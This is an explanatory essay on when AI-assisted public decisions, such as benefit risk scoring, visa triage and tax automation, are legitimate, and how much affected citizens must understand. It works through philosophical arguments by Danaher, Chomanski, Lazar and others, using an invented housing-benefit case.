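# The legitimacy of AI-assisted public decisions and how much citizens must understand

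## AI-assisted public decisions and what legitimacy means

Public authorities use software to help them decide who receives a benefit, who gets a visa, which child goes to which school and where the police patrol. Some of this software follows rules that officials wrote, and some uses machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from records of past cases. An AI-assisted public decision is one in which an AI output (a score, classification, recommendation or draft) influences a result for which a public official or agency is responsible. An official usually signs the decision, so the person affected faces a process that is partly human and partly computed, and may understand little of either part. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists all ask how much that person must be able to understand before there is good reason to accept the decision as legitimate, but they do not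 always mean the same thing by "legitimate".

### Forms of human involvement

A common way to classify decisions shared between humans and algorithms comes from the debate over how much a military drone may do without a human command. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* applies the distinction to government, using tax enforcement as the example. With a human in the loop, the algorithm selects taxpayers for audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, the system runs continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses on its own, though officials can still decline to follow them. With the human out of the loop, the system does everything.

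All three forms exist. Canada keeps a human in the loop when it processes applications for a visitor record, the document that lets a visitor stay longer. Software approves the eligibility of routine applications, and officers fully review the rest. According to *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a page by the country's immigration department (IRCC), the software never refuses anyone, and an officer runs the security checks and makes the final decision in every case. Poland's employment service had humans on the loop between 2014 and 2019, when an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers had the authority to override the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the scheme. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority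 for the EU's own institutions.

German tax offices make some decisions with humans out of the loop. They processed just under 22 percent of tax returns fully automatically in 2024, according to the Bund der Steuerzahler, a taxpayers' association, and nearly 23 percent in 2025, according to osna.fm's *Tax Return Processing Delays Rise in Germany, Prompting Calls for Judicial Reform*. Full automation does not require machine learning. Canada grants some electronic travel authorisations with no officer involved, and the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists that system as using only rules written by officers.

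These labels describe the human's role but not what the machine contributes. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, examines European migration systems and asks which step an authority has automated, and for what purpose. She finds that authorities use automation to sort cases among officials, flag people for investigation, and generate evidence. The difference matters because authorities tend to defend a tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. From 2015 to 2020 the British Home Office rated visa applicants at three levels of risk, partly by nationality, and the rating determined how closely an officer examined each application. When the tool was challenged in court, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto argues that allocation can shape the outcome, because applicants of certain nationalities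 were more likely to be refused and waited longer for that decision. The EDPS adds that where officials accept an output because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a human signs the decision.

### The benefit case

An invented case will make the later distinctions easier to follow. A tenant claims housing benefit from a city benefits office. Software gives each claim a risk score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the claim more closely resembles past claims in which officials found errors. The office has set a threshold of 0.60. It pays claims below the threshold after a routine document check and sends the rest to an official for review. The tenant's claim scores 0.72. The official reads the file, notices regular transfers in the tenant's bank statements, counts them as undeclared income and refuses the claim.

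An official reads the file before the office refuses any claim, so there is a human in the loop. But the software alone chose this tenant for review, which makes this a case of automated suspicion in Palmiotto's classification. If the claim had scored 0.55, no one would have studied the bank statements and the office would have paid. The refusal therefore depended on the score, even though the score was not the ground for it. The tenant also cannot tell from the letter whether the official saw the score of 0.72 before reading the statements, or whether it made ordinary transfers look suspicious.

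### Two senses of legitimacy

Whether the office had the right to decide this way is a question of normative legitimacy, which gives an authority the right to decide and gives the people subject to it a reason to comply. Most importantly, that reason holds even when they think the decision is wrong. A tenant who insists that the transfers repaid a loan may still have reason to appeal through the proper channel rather than, say, withhold the rent in protest. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision or an authority is rightful, which surveys and experiments measure. Most residents of the city could trust the scoring software even if the office had no right to decide this way.

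The second sense, perceived legitimacy, has a long history in social science. Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief in it. Later researchers adopted this idea, often without recognizing, as he did, that it describes only one side of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, find the same tendency in writing on automated decisions. They call perceived legitimacy "descriptive" and argue that it cannot replace normative legitimacy. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is judging the practice, not reporting public opinion. People believe an authority is legitimate because they think it meets some standard, so their belief depends on that standard, which a poll does not examine.

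This can do harm when public belief is wrong. Belief often matches the facts, and Stone and Mittelstadt allow that public opinion can then serve as a rough guide. But Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all passed for upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect belief to differ more from the facts with automated systems. The more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider it, an effect they call embeddedness. Computation also looks objective, especially when it uses large datasets, and private ownership of the software keeps outsiders from checking how it works. The embeddedness argument is the least secure of these for public administration, since it draws partly on research about consumers and digital platforms. The effect may not extend to a benefits office that people visit rarely and reluctantly.

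Treating acceptance as proof of legitimacy gives an authority an incentive to work on acceptance and ignore everything else, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* warns in its conclusion. The benefits office could win over its claimants with a friendlier letter while keeping a threshold it had no power to set. Likewise, widespread dislike of a system does not show that the authority lacks the right to use it. Public belief in an authority's legitimacy still matters, because an authority that nobody trusts will struggle to operate, and public disapproval can force an institution to change, as it did in the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple.

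Stone and Mittelstadt also defend a narrower and more disputable thesis, that legitimacy concerns who may hold power. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they separate this question from how power should be exercised and what it may be used for. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency concern how power is exercised. Being well-meaning and a far better investor than your friend does not entitle you to run your friend's finances. Nor does using power well make its holder legitimate. The apartheid state was right to enforce its law against murder, but it remained illegitimate. An authority can still lose legitimacy through how it uses power or what it uses it for, if the power was granted on condition of fairness or a proper purpose and the authority ignored that condition.

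Some philosophers reject so sharp a line and hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. Danaher favours a mixed view in which both procedure and outcome count, because considering only one leads to odd results. If only outcomes counted, cruelty to witnesses could be excused when it made verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that reliably ended badly could likewise be excused if only procedure counted. On any of these views, being legitimate still differs from seeming legitimate.

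The benefit case raises a question about who holds power, which is separate from accuracy. The law already empowers the office to decide claims, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that existing legitimate powers need no new authorization. But suppose that a software company chose which facts about a tenant feed the score, and that 0.60 was its default setting. The company would then have a say over benefits that no one gave it. Stone and Mittelstadt see such a shift in COMPAS, an American tool for assessing defendants before trial, which gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state.

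Stone and Mittelstadt place more hope in democratic authorisation as a basis for this new power than in consent or in reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. Under democratic authorisation, elected bodies and regulators set the limits, and experts settle the technical details within them. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that real democracies distribute influence unequally, and they treat the resulting legitimacy as a matter of degree. Consent can hardly justify the power, because a tenant who needs housing benefit has no other office to go to and could not know enough about the software to give informed consent. Reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept are unlikely to settle the threshold, because a lower one catches more errors but puts more honest tenants under investigation, and reasonable people weigh those harms differently.

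Political scientists often divide legitimacy by stages instead. Their terms go back to David Easton's and Fritz Scharpf's work on political systems, and Schmidt (2010) extended them in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. Input legitimacy depends on citizens' participation and representation in making the rules. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation. Output legitimacy depends on whether the resulting policies work for the people. In the benefit case, input legitimacy depends on whether elected representatives approved the scoring, throughput legitimacy on whether the review was careful and open to challenge, and output legitimacy on whether the scheme pays the right tenants.

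The three terms are used in both senses of legitimacy. Schmidt uses them as criteria for judging the EU. Starke and Lünich's survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), uses them to describe the perceptions of 572 participants, who rated decision-making by politicians, by AI, or by both together. A finding that "throughput legitimacy" is high may therefore mean either that the process is sound or that people view it favourably.

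### Explanation, justification, lawfulness and opacity

An explanation is information that lets a given audience understand how and why a decision came about. Comprehensibility is the degree to which a person without special training can, with reasonable effort, understand how and why the authority made the decision. A decision can have a good explanation and still lack comprehensibility, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to the tenant. Justifiability is the existence of good reasons for a decision or a system, whether or not those reasons produced it. If the official had refused the claim out of irritation, but the tenant's income was over the limit, the refusal would have been justifiable even though its explanation was irritation. Lawfulness is conformity with the legal powers, procedures and rights that bind the authority. The official may explain the refusal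 truthfully and clearly and still have acted unlawfully, if the rules say that money from a repaid loan is not income.

Opacity here means lack of access to how a system works, whichever of three sources it comes from. Jenna Burrell distinguishes them in *How the machine thinks* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The benefits office, for example, may withhold the list of facts behind the score for fear that claimants would game it. The second is technical illiteracy, since most tenants would not understand the code even if the office published it. The third arises from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. A model may combine so many factors that even its developers cannot follow how it gets from a file to a score of 0.72. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or expert help partly makes up for illiteracy, but neither makes a model simple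 enough for a person to follow. Danaher, who argues that incomprehensible procedures threaten legitimacy, uses "opacity" only for what human reason cannot penetrate and treats secrecy as a separate worry, which he calls hiddenness.

### Levels of understanding

"Understanding the decision" can mean anything from knowing that a computer was involved to following its calculations. The five-step scale below was made for this reference report and is not an established measure.

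| Level | What the person understands | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That the authority used AI | Software scored the claim before an official read it |
| 2 | Who decided, and under what law | An official of the benefits office refused the claim under the housing benefit rules |
| 3 | The reasons in one's own case | The score of 0.72 exceeded 0.60 and triggered a review; the official then counted the bank transfers as undeclared income |
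| 4 | How the system is built and performs | Which past claims the developers used, who set the threshold, how often review finds nothing wrong, and whether some groups of tenants face review more often |
| 5 | How the model works inside | How the model turned the details of this claim into 0.72 and not, say, 0.58 |

Each level is more technical than the last, but a person can reach a higher level without the ones below it. The tenant's letter might name the official, cite the rules and mention the transfers, which covers level 2 and half of level 3, without mentioning software. Visa applicants in Canada can be in this position. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants who are refused or face a long delay often cannot tell whether automated sorting was used on their file. They may know the result and the responsible department but still lack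 level 1.

Level 4 does not require level 5 either. An auditor can count how many honest tenants the software sends to review without opening the model. Such figures provide evidence for a system-level justification, a public defence of the whole scheme that sets out its purpose, what it optimises, how well it works and whom it benefits or burdens. They would not explain why the tenant's own claim scored 0.72. A developer who could trace that score through the model might still not know which rule the official applied to the bank transfers.

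## The argument that a decision nobody can comprehend is illegitimate

The tenant's risk score may come from a model that not even its developers can understand. Danaher argues that governing through such systems endangers the state's right to decide. He uses "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, as a neutral term for governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what the people in the system can do. The term does not imply that machines have seized power, and it covers the benefits office even though an official signs every refusal.

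### The threat of algocracy

Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. In Danaher's version, Estlund's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produced them, and the legitimacy of a public procedure depends on reaching the better ones.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
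3. If such people exist, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the authority.
4. So decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite is in charge.

Estlund does not want rule by experts. He intends his argument as a warning to people who judge government only by its results, since they will find it hard to accept the first premise and reject the conclusion. He avoids the conclusion by requiring that a procedure be justifiable to the people under it by reasons they can access and understand. Experts can fail this requirement even when they are right. Some cannot explain how they reach their judgments, and others know their reasons but cannot make the public understand them. People may also keep deferring to a group long after everyone has forgotten why it deserved deference.

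Estlund had in mind a stable class of people with generally superior judgment. Danaher adopts a broader definition, on which epistocracy arises whenever a society gives some group authority because it seems to know better, even for a single kind of decision or a short time. A computer system can then take the place of the experts. He continues the numbering:

5. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
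6. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves less room for either.
7. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Premise 6 links opacity to lost participation, and Danaher illustrates the link with Amazon's warehouses. Under a method called chaotic storage, software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit beside a kettle. The workers know the method is meant to use space efficiently, but no person can keep track of where everything is, so they need the software to plot a route to every item. Danaher fears that government could gradually become just as dependent, by adopting simple systems for their speed and accuracy and then replacing them with ones that nobody can follow or do without. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes a more abrupt case, in which Albania's government announced that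 an AI avatar would choose the suppliers for all public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, to remove corruption and bias.

Danaher argues that secrecy, the complexity of machine learning and the way software accumulates all make it hard to build systems that people can understand. Programmers usually add a new algorithm to older ones that other teams wrote. The output depends on how they all interact, so someone who understood only the newest algorithm would not understand the whole system.

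Danaher argues that citizens need more than a rough understanding, such as knowing that a tax system picks out likely evaders without knowing which facts it uses. In his view, treating citizens as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors that make the system work. He does not ask for a very detailed understanding, and his demand is closest to level 4 on the five-level scale, which covers how the system is built and performs. That leaves a gap in the argument, because the complexity of machine learning mainly prevents understanding at level 5, how the model works inside, which level 4 does not require. The gap is only partial, since it can be hard to tell how much weight a complex model gives a particular fact, and a critic would want to know that.

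### Resistance and accommodation

Danaher doubts that blocking or dismantling these systems is practical, because the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also thinks it would often be wrong. Tax agencies are short of staff, software can find evasion that officials miss, and the recovered money pays for public services. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky adds that automation can protect minorities by leaving less room for officials' prejudices. Danaher is more cautious, since programmers can build prejudice into software, but he thinks careful design could reduce it. He therefore treats opacity as one drawback to weigh against gains in results and fairness.

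This weighing is hard to reconcile with premise 5. If a legitimate procedure *must* allow comprehension, no amount of recovered tax can make up for its absence. If the gains can outweigh the loss, comprehension is valuable but not required. Danaher's view that procedure and outcome both count towards legitimacy fits the second reading better.

The other response is to keep the systems and help people understand or control them. The obvious way is human review, which Danaher considers insufficient. If a model is beyond human understanding, the reviewer cannot follow it either. If experts can follow it, citizens and courts have to take their word, which is again a form of epistocracy. People already rely on experts for much of what government does, but Danaher replies that this is a compromise worth overcoming if possible, and that data mining widens the gap between experts and everyone else.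 The drawback of this reply is that it implies much of ordinary administration already falls short of full legitimacy.

His remaining proposals are meant to strengthen citizens directly. Drugs or implants that improve thinking might bring everyone up to the level of the most capable people, but even they cannot follow the most complex systems. "Sousveillance", in which citizens record the officials who watch them, provides evidence about officials but does not explain how an algorithm reaches its decisions.

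Private AI assistants could explain decisions to citizens, but citizens would depend on whoever built the assistants, and the organisations with the most data would still benefit most. Danaher also notes that when chess teams paired a person with a computer, the strongest players were often poor partners because they second-guessed the machine. Citizens might likewise do best by deferring to their assistants, and so receive advice without understanding the decision. Some philosophers hold that tools can form part of a person's mind, in which case the assistant's understanding might count as the citizen's own. Danaher answers that using a calculator does not give anyone a conscious grasp of the steps, and that legitimate participation needs such a grasp. Merging human minds with the machines might provide it, but he considers that fanciful and doubts that the individual citizen, whose participation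 was meant to be protected, would still exist afterwards.

He sees most promise in combining a law that permits only systems the most able people can understand with enhancement that brings everyone else up to their level. He doubts this would happen in time.

### A weaker condition

Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, shares the concern about opacity but proposes a weaker premise. He finds in Danaher's argument a strong comprehensibility condition, though he doubts that Danaher fully accepts it. Under this condition, government decisions have no legitimacy without comprehensibility and informed participation. Under Chomanski's weak condition, their absence is a prima facie reason to think legitimacy is diminished, a reason that stronger ones can outweigh. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to justify doing so.

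The weak condition can still be demanding, as Chomanski shows with an invented case. Springfield's charter requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council advertises a meeting that is open to everyone but holds it in a place accessible only by helicopter, so the rich Mr. Burns can attend but the poor Cletus cannot. Inequality is only part of the problem. Even if everyone had the same income, the meeting would still be wrong unless everyone could easily afford the flight. The council would need a powerful reason for its choice, such as the participants' safety or the fact that the proposal concerned only taxes on helicopter owners.

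Publishing the code of a benefits system is like holding that meeting. Anyone may read it, but few people have the training to understand it. A government therefore cannot call a decision comprehensible just because someone with enough time and money could work it out. Premise 5 is ambiguous on this point because it says that procedures must "allow for" comprehension. A formal opportunity to understand satisfies those words even when most of the people affected cannot make use of it.

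Chomanski expects many citizens to lack either the motivation or the resources to learn a difficult subject. A single vote hardly ever changes a policy, so a voter can reasonably choose not to study policy at all. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. When some local governments introduced computer mapping tools to involve residents in city planning, participation did not rise. Krek (2005), whom Chomanski quotes, attributes this to the high effort and low personal benefit of learning to use them. Voters have even less reason to study software they never expect to encounter, such as a system that scores families for the risk of child abuse.

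The people who do encounter such systems are often poor and least able to pay for the training. Free courses could help, but Chomanski notes that schooling often fails to teach what it sets out to. An informed minority might still sway elections if everyone else voted at random, because the random votes would cancel out. But if uninformed voters share the same mistakes, they can outvote the minority. At this stage of the argument, he concludes that governments have a presumptive duty not to decide by algorithm unless the people most likely to be affected can understand the basis of the decisions.

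### The comparison with human judges

Chomanski then argues the other side with stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. An ideal Oona weighs the evidence and gives her true reasons. A realistic Oona is harsher when hungry or when her polo team has lost, and she wants to please the nobles. Suppose a sage advises the realistic Oona but never explains the advice, and trustworthy auditors find that her verdicts are more accurate with it. Chomanski thinks taking the advice is clearly an improvement.

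Next, suppose Oona develops a sense of who is guilty that she cannot put into words, and her accuracy rises further. If that is also an improvement, Chomanski argues, it should be acceptable for her to defer to the sage whenever they disagree, provided this makes her equally accurate. In both cases she cannot give reasons for some of her verdicts. The sage stands for an opaque algorithm. Chomanski cites studies in which people judged more accurately with a machine's advice than alone, and others in which the machine alone was even more accurate.

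The comparison also works against human decision-makers because they often misreport their own reasons. Chomanski relies on Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer's 2010 review of research on judges. In one study they reviewed, judges deciding on bail said they had considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions simply followed the prosecutors' recommendations. Comparing an opaque machine with a judge who gives true reasons therefore idealizes the judge.

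He resolves the tension between the two halves of his paper in the same way. Ideally, citizens would understand how their government decides, but most of them do not, with or without algorithms, so they may have little to lose when an algorithm takes part. He suggests asking instead whether the system improves social outcomes.

This resolution is too broad, because rational ignorance describes voters, who gain almost nothing from studying a policy. A tenant who has lost housing benefit may have months of rent at stake and a strong reason to find out why. The helicopter case was about people like this tenant, so other people's indifference does not resolve it. Choosing not to know is also different from being excluded. A resident who skips an accessible meeting can attend the next one, or benefit when a journalist or a tenants' association goes. But if the office keeps its software closed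 to all outsiders, none of them can examine it on the tenant's behalf.

The evidence about judges is stronger, but written reasons are useful even when they did not cause the verdict. A higher court can test them against the law and overturn the decision if they are bad, so a judge's reasons may fail to explain the decision and still show whether it was justifiable. The sage offers neither an explanation nor a justification. The official in the benefits office does give reasons, because the refusal rests on bank transfers that the tenant can dispute. The comparison with judges therefore gives more support to an AI-assisted decision with an official's reasons than to a machine's verdict without any.

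The stories about Oona also assume that auditors can measure accuracy. The benefits office has only a record of the errors officials found in past claims, and they found errors only where they looked. Deferring to the sage affects more than accuracy, because it gives the sage the power to convict. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a question of who may hold power, so they would ask who authorised that.

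### Opacity and the rights of the public

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity can make government illegitimate, but only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the obligations owed to the public. On this view, the arguments so far oversimplify the problem by counting a lack of comprehension against legitimacy in itself, whether decisively or as one factor among others. In the benefit case, a letter that concealed the reason for the refusal would leave the tenant unable to use the right to appeal. If the letter explained the problem with the transfers and the tenant could contest it, the model's complexity would not by itself harm that right. It might still harm another right. For example, if the score depended on nationality, the tenant could be discriminated against and never find out.

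Volkov's second, more surprising step is to argue that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these rights and obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. He concludes only that opponents of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule would be legitimate. His question concerns a whole political system run by an algorithm, so this step matters less when an official makes the decision. The benefits office still owes the tenant a lawful decision and a fair chance to appeal, even if it has bought software to help. The first step still applies, and it makes the question of understanding more precise by asking what the tenant needs to know to use a tenant's rights.

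*Volkov's* view conflicts with *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which treats opacity itself as a defect of legitimacy unless people can get reasons or "credible substitutes" for them. It argues that people otherwise cannot form the beliefs that confer rightful authority. But this argument confuses perceived legitimacy with normative legitimacy, since a persuasive false explanation could produce the same beliefs. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, avoids the problem by requiring that reasonably competent citizens be able to determine whether they are in fact governed legitimately.

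### Cheaper explanations from AI

The helicopter case depends on decisions being hard to understand, and AI might make them much easier to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes using AI this way in American government, where he thinks agencies have become too complex for courts, Congress and the public to follow. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to revise one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and in the process handled 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule.

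Caputo suggests that agencies publish a chatbot alongside each proposed rule. A person could ask how the rule would affect them, and each answer would cite the document in the official record that supports it. AI could also write individual explanations to replace the standard letters agencies send when they refuse a claim. In his example, a disability claimant learns that the medical evidence did not rule out sedentary work, which jobs an expert thought the claimant could still do, and what evidence an appeal would need. The same tool could explain deadlines and procedures to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

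When a decision rests on rules and case files, a chatbot working from the official record could answer much of the objection that understanding takes too much time and effort. It would also weaken the case for rational ignorance, since it may be worth a minute to ask a question even if it isn't worth taking a statistics course. Decisions made by AI models are harder to explain. Caputo accepts that the reasons behind an advanced AI system's decision exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity inside the model that nobody can yet interpret. The chatbot couldn't supply those reasons because they wouldn't be in the record.

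His answer is that people equipped to handle the complexity should deal with it, while citizens see only a simple interface. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, data, error rates, tests and later changes. Auditors would check that the system behaves as the agency claims, and courts would check that the agency followed proper audit procedures.

Relying on a chatbot's explanations saves people some of the effort of understanding a decision, but they have to trust the chatbot. Chomanski had already pointed out that it takes technical skill to check the accuracy of a counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. Checking a chatbot's explanation takes technical skill too, and the agency that refused the claim may also run the chatbot. Caputo recognises that an agency could use it to play up the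 benefits of a proposal, or to offer claimants a justification designed to discourage appeals. He replies that officials' letters can mislead in the same way. He also proposes that independent reviewers check whether samples of the chatbot's explanations of proposed rules are balanced, and that people be able to sue over slanted explanations. The public would then have to trust the reviewers, which is the dependence on experts that worried Danaher.

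How much a person must take on trust depends on what the AI tool explains. If the explanation is that the office counted four transfers from the tenant's sister as income, the tenant needs no technical skill to find them on a bank statement and reply that the transfers repaid a loan. If the explanation is that the score of 0.72 was mainly due to a recent change of address, the tenant can confirm the move but has no way to tell whether it raised the score. An AI explanation of the official's reasoning can therefore give the tenant real understanding with little effort, while an explanation of the score must be taken on trust. Auditors could make that trust more reasonable by comparing a sample of explanations with the model's actual behaviour and publishing how often the explanations were wrong.

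## How much a citizen must be able to find out

If opacity matters because it stops people from using their rights, how much must they be able to find out? Lazar derives an answer from what entitles anyone to hold power over others. The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari derive theirs from each citizen's interest in seeing that the state treats everyone as an equal. Both answers require a lot from a benefits office, but neither requires tenants to follow the calculations inside a model.

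### Power that nobody can check

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Such power always needs justification, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places them below whoever holds it, and takes shared decisions out of their hands. Justifying it fully means answering the three questions that Stone and Mittelstadt borrowed from him: what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who may hold it.

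Lazar argues that those who hold power exercise it in the right way when they stay within limits fixed in advance, apply known rules consistently, and answer to people who can challenge their decisions and replace them. Citizens cannot enforce any of this if they cannot tell whether the office complies. He therefore adds a publicity requirement, under which the people who authorise power must be able to determine whether its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. The requirement also protects equality. The office has power over tenants, but tenants and their fellow citizens have power over the office through the rules they impose on it, and they lose that power if they cannot see what the office does. Lazar even says that if you cannot tell whether others treat you as an equal, they do not. That is plausible for a lasting relationship between citizens and a state, which depends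 partly on how both sides understand it, but less so for a single claim, which the office may have paid correctly whether or not anyone can check.

Lazar's argument about who may hold power starts from consent. A neighbour who sees a stranger driving away in your car has reason to step in unless the stranger can show that you agreed, perhaps by holding up your keys. Consent also counts for little if you did not know what you were agreeing to, and you must be able to withdraw it. Lazar thinks the same conditions apply when a community authorises someone to govern.

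Lazar illustrates this with a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to penalise littering. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. If the constable had real authority, the order itself would give you a reason to obey. But the constable cannot prove the appointment and you cannot check it, so Lazar concludes that the town failed to grant authority.

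A police force can confirm the appointment of an officer who has lost a badge, but nobody can confirm the constable's appointment. A critic who says the constable, like that officer, has authority and merely lacks proof would overlook this difference. The benefits office falls between the two cases, because any tenant can look up the statute that lets it decide claims but may find no record of who chose the threshold of 0.60 or who allowed them to choose it.

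### What the authority must be able to explain

A "reasonably competent" citizen must be able to check all this. Lazar does not expect the state to tailor an explanation to everyone's abilities, since citizenship demands some effort. He also does not think it is enough for people to feel that they understand. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory feel that they understand American politics, but their understanding has no justification. So an authority could not meet his standard by showing that people find its explanations satisfying.

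The table applies his list of what explanations must reveal to the benefit case.

| What the explanation must reveal | What citizens can then check | In the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| The rules applied, and any changes made to suit the software | Whether the law permits those rules | Whether the office may select claims for review by score |
| The evidence, including the data behind the model | Whether it is proper evidence for this decision | Which facts about tenants feed the score |
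| The treatment of like cases | Whether an irrelevant feature made a difference | Whether a tenant with the same finances but another nationality would also score 0.72 |
| Robustness | Whether the result was an accident | Whether a trivial change in the file would bring the score below 0.60 |
| The features that drove the result | Whether the system relied on a cause where the decision calls for one | Whether the score reflects the tenant's conduct or only a resemblance to other tenants |
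| The part each person played | Who must answer for the result | Who set the threshold, and whether the official saw the score first |
| The chain of authorisation | Whether each of them had the right to decide | Whether the office or the software company had the power to set 0.60 |

The first row matters because software can hide the rules it applies. Lazar cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefit payments, which averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied. The reason robustness matters is less obvious. Two models can be equally accurate across all claims and still score one tenant's claim differently, at 0.72 and 0.45. If an engineer picked between them arbitrarily, that choice sent the tenant to review, and the overall accuracy figure would not show it.

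Lazar suggests testing whether a system treats like cases alike by using counterfactual explanations that change a feature such as race and hold the relevant facts constant. He admits that this test can fail, because a model can infer race from other facts in the file. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that if a child protection system used counterfactual explanations to tell parents what they must change to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, though they could not question the advice. Her objection concerns counterfactuals that authorities use to direct people's behaviour, so it does little to undermine Lazar's use of them to detect discrimination. She also criticises Lazar and others for neglecting what makes an explanation good. That is too harsh given his list, but the list doesn't explain how to present, for example, a robustness test so that a competent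 citizen could judge it.

Most of the list belongs to level 2 (who decided, and under what law) and level 4 (how the system is built and performs). Only the features that drove the result come close to level 5, and Lazar asks for models that reveal them "where possible". He says the publicity requirement does not demand a technical account of how an inscrutable model works. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) also finds great value in information short of such an account, arguing that disclosing the proxies and procedures behind decisions exposes bias, improves performance and lets people challenge errors. A proxy is a measurable substitute for what an authority wants to know. In the benefit case, the errors that officials happened to find are a proxy for all errors. A tenants' association could object to that substitution without seeing any of the model's calculations.

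Lazar is less hopeful about the most powerful AI systems. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he finds it very hard to see how they could satisfy even a publicity requirement. This matters if an office replaces a narrow scoring tool with a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list everything such a model draws on when it recommends a refusal, whereas a developer can list the facts that feed a risk score.

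### An explanation for the whole community

Lazar thinks the authority owes its explanation mainly to the political community, whereas most arguments for explaining decisions focus on the person affected. Suppose the tenant really was over the income limit but the office had no power to select claims by score. The tenant may have no complaint about losing the benefit, but everyone else can still object to how the office selected the claim, because they have a collective right to settle who exercises power over them and how.

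The office therefore need not explain every decision, but it must be able to if asked. Sometimes it can meet this requirement by explaining the whole system. For Lazar, the choice between the two depends on the stakes for each individual and how practical a detailed explanation would be. His approach also makes it less of a problem that people can game a system once they know how it works. The office could explain its fraud indicators to elected representatives in confidence, just as an army should explain its use of AI to representatives of the civilians it protects, but not to the enemy.

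A confidential briefing to a parliamentary committee does little to help a refused tenant. The committee might be satisfied that the scoring is lawful while the tenant still does not know which transfers caused the problem. But Lazar's account of legitimate procedure also includes due process, which lets people facing an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons and defend themselves. His theory therefore requires level 3, the reasons in one's own case, when an office refuses a claim. Levels 2 and 4 would usually be enough for the many claims it pays without dispute.

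### Seeing that the state treats people as equals

Beckman and his colleagues build on the democratic theory of Thomas Christiano, who holds that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. Because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and misread other people's interests in ways that favour their own, Christiano concludes that citizens must also be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. He calls this condition public equality. It requires only that a person with normal faculties who makes a reasonable effort can confirm the equal treatment. Some secrecy is still allowed, so a court may protect the privacy of a child on trial.

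Christiano applies this mainly to legislatures. Agencies and courts have authority chiefly because they carry out the legislature's decisions, and Beckman and his colleagues propose two conditions for citizens to be able to tell whether these bodies do so. The reason-giving condition requires reasons that connect the decision to the law and to the facts of the particular case. The accessibility condition requires that the person affected and others with a stake in the decision be able to obtain those reasons.

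Their example of the first condition is a speeding fine. The police may fine a driver whose measured speed was over the limit, but they may not fine someone for driving a sports car, even if sports car drivers speed more often, because that statistic doesn't show how this person drove. Machine learning classifies people by their resemblance to past cases, so a decision that rests on its output alone is like the sports car fine. Predictions of reoffending have a further flaw. They measure how closely a defendant resembles people who reoffended *and were caught*, who may differ from reoffenders as a whole.

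In the benefit case the score led only to a review, so a closer parallel than the sports car fine would be police who check the speed of sports cars more often than that of other cars. They would fine only drivers whose speed they had measured, but careful drivers of sports cars would be stopped more often. Beckman and his colleagues regard profiling as a departure from reasons about the individual, so they have grounds to object to the extra stops too. But a review is a lighter burden than a refusal, and statistics about the whole system may be enough to justify it if they show that reviews find many real errors and spare most honest tenants.

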